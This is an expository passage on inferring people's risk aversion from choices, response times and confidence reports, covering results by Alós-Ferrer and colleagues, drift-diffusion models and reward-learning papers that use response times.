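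Suppose a client's answers put their risk aversion coefficient, ω, between 1.01 and 1.50. The portfolio formula from the previous section then recommends anything from 67% to 99% in stocks. The least favourable ω is 1.50, because higher risk aversion lowers the value of every risky portfolio, so an adviser guarding against it would choose 67%. If the client's true ω is 1.01, that choice costs them about $210 a year on savings of $100,000. An adviser that instead minimises the largest possible loss from misjudging ω would choose about 81%, and the client would lose at most about $65 a year. The range doesn't account for the portfolio formula's doubtful assumptions.

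### What response times can add

People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. In *Time Will Tell* (2018; journal version 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this regularity to infer preferences with fewer assumptions about noise. They point out that we can infer nothing about preferences from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise. A person who usually chooses y over x might still have a higher average utility for x if the noise is lopsided.

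Random preferences can produce this. Suppose someone's ω is 0.5 on 60% of occasions, when they prefer the sure $5 to x by 1.12 units of utility, and 0 on the rest, when they prefer x by 1.90. They take the $5 on 60% of occasions, but the average utility gap slightly favours x. A learner that assumes symmetric noise in utility would wrongly conclude that the average gap favours the $5.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that y has at least as high an average utility as x if, for every time limit t,

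(1 − p)·Fₓ(t) ≤ p·F_y(t),

where p is the share of choices that go to y, and Fₓ(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of x choices and y choices made within t. In other words, however short the time limit, the person has made at least as many choices of y as of x within it. The result assumes that larger utility gaps always produce faster choices, but not any particular speed or shape of noise. In the example, the person's fastest choices are all for x, because those gaps are larger. The condition fails, so the method correctly declines to infer a preference for the $5.

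If the learner assumes symmetric noise, it can also rank two options that the person never compared, as long as they compared both with a third. Suppose the person usually chooses a over this reference option, and b over it too. They should be faster to choose the option with the larger utility advantage. For each option, the learner finds how often the person chooses it over the reference, p, and then the response time within which a fraction 1/(2p) of those choices were made, which is two thirds when p = 0.75. Half of all the noisy utility gaps are larger than the average gap, and these produce the fastest choices, so this is the response time for the average gap.

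Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested this method on two existing lottery experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices in lottery pairs it had not used. They compared it with four standard models, which combined CRRA or CARA utility with noise in either utility or the risk coefficient. The best of these predicted 60% and 59%.

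This is a large improvement, but the method needs many repetitions of each pair. In the first experiment, each person made 960 choices. The method also returns only a ranking, not an ω, though the ranking can put bounds on ω if the options include sure amounts. For example, anyone who ranks x between $2 and $3 has an ω between 0.46 and 0.72.

To predict how often people would choose each option, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani had to add the strong-utility assumption that noise has the same distribution for every pair of options. The method then lost its clear advantage. In the first experiment, a model that adds noise to CRRA utility predicted better, with an average error of 14 percentage points, compared with 21 for the method. In the second, random preferences with CRRA utility had an error of 19 points, compared with 26 for the method, but this difference was not significant after correcting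 for multiple tests.

### Response times in reward learning

AI researchers have mostly used response times with a more specific model, the drift-diffusion model. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that drifts towards the better option while fluctuating at random, and the person chooses when the total reaches a boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a drift equal to the difference in reward, d, and boundaries at ½ and −½. The average decision time T and the probability P of choosing the better option then satisfy

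d = (P − ½) / T,

so the two measurements together give the size of the preference directly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone can't always let a reward model adapt to a new person from examples, and shows that adding response times can remove this obstacle.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times are most useful when preferences are strong. If someone always picks the same option, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it, but the speed of those choices might. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds a training objective in which small errors in the response-time model don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) also learns the strength of preferences from response times, without estimating the full distribution of those times.

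For risk attitudes, this model still relies on the logit assumption. With these boundaries, the probability of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is the logit rule with λ = 1. If d is a difference in expected utility, the model has the same problem with stakes. Under this model, a person with ω = 0.5 would decide between x and $5 about five times faster if all payoffs were 100 times larger, not counting reading time. That seems unlikely for a choice about hundreds of dollars.

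The drift-diffusion model also fits some kinds of risky choice badly. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, combined it with prospect theory and fitted it to 14 datasets with 1,388 participants. The combined model described response times poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble or chose between simple lotteries, and better when both lotteries had more than one prize above zero. So although a choice between a gamble and a sure amount is safer for inferring ω, this model may fit it poorly. The estimated preferences were similar with and without response times, so adding the times may not change much in practice.

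### Asking how hard a choice was

A learner could instead ask people how confident they are in each choice. But Chambers and colleagues show that, in their framework, people can be more confident that they have picked the better option and still obtain less utility on average. Confidence tracks average utility when people are paid only for being right, as in many perception experiments. With gambles, it also matters how much better the right option is, and someone can be unsure which of two gambles is better because the difference is trivial.

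One proposed check is to ask a person how much compensation they would need to switch to the other option. An answer in units of utility would equal the average utility gained from understanding the choice. But people answer in money, and converting money to utility requires the utility function the learner is trying to estimate.

For a choice between a gamble x and $5, a learner could avoid this conversion by asking how much to add to both of the gamble's prizes before the person would choose it over the $5. This amount, the compensating premium, doesn't depend on how anyone scales utility. But the answers will be noisy, and O'Donoghue and colleagues' comparison of choices with valuations suggests that people may look more cautious in one than in the other. The learner would also need a noise model for these answers, and could test it by asking the same people to choose between the improved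 gamble and the $5.
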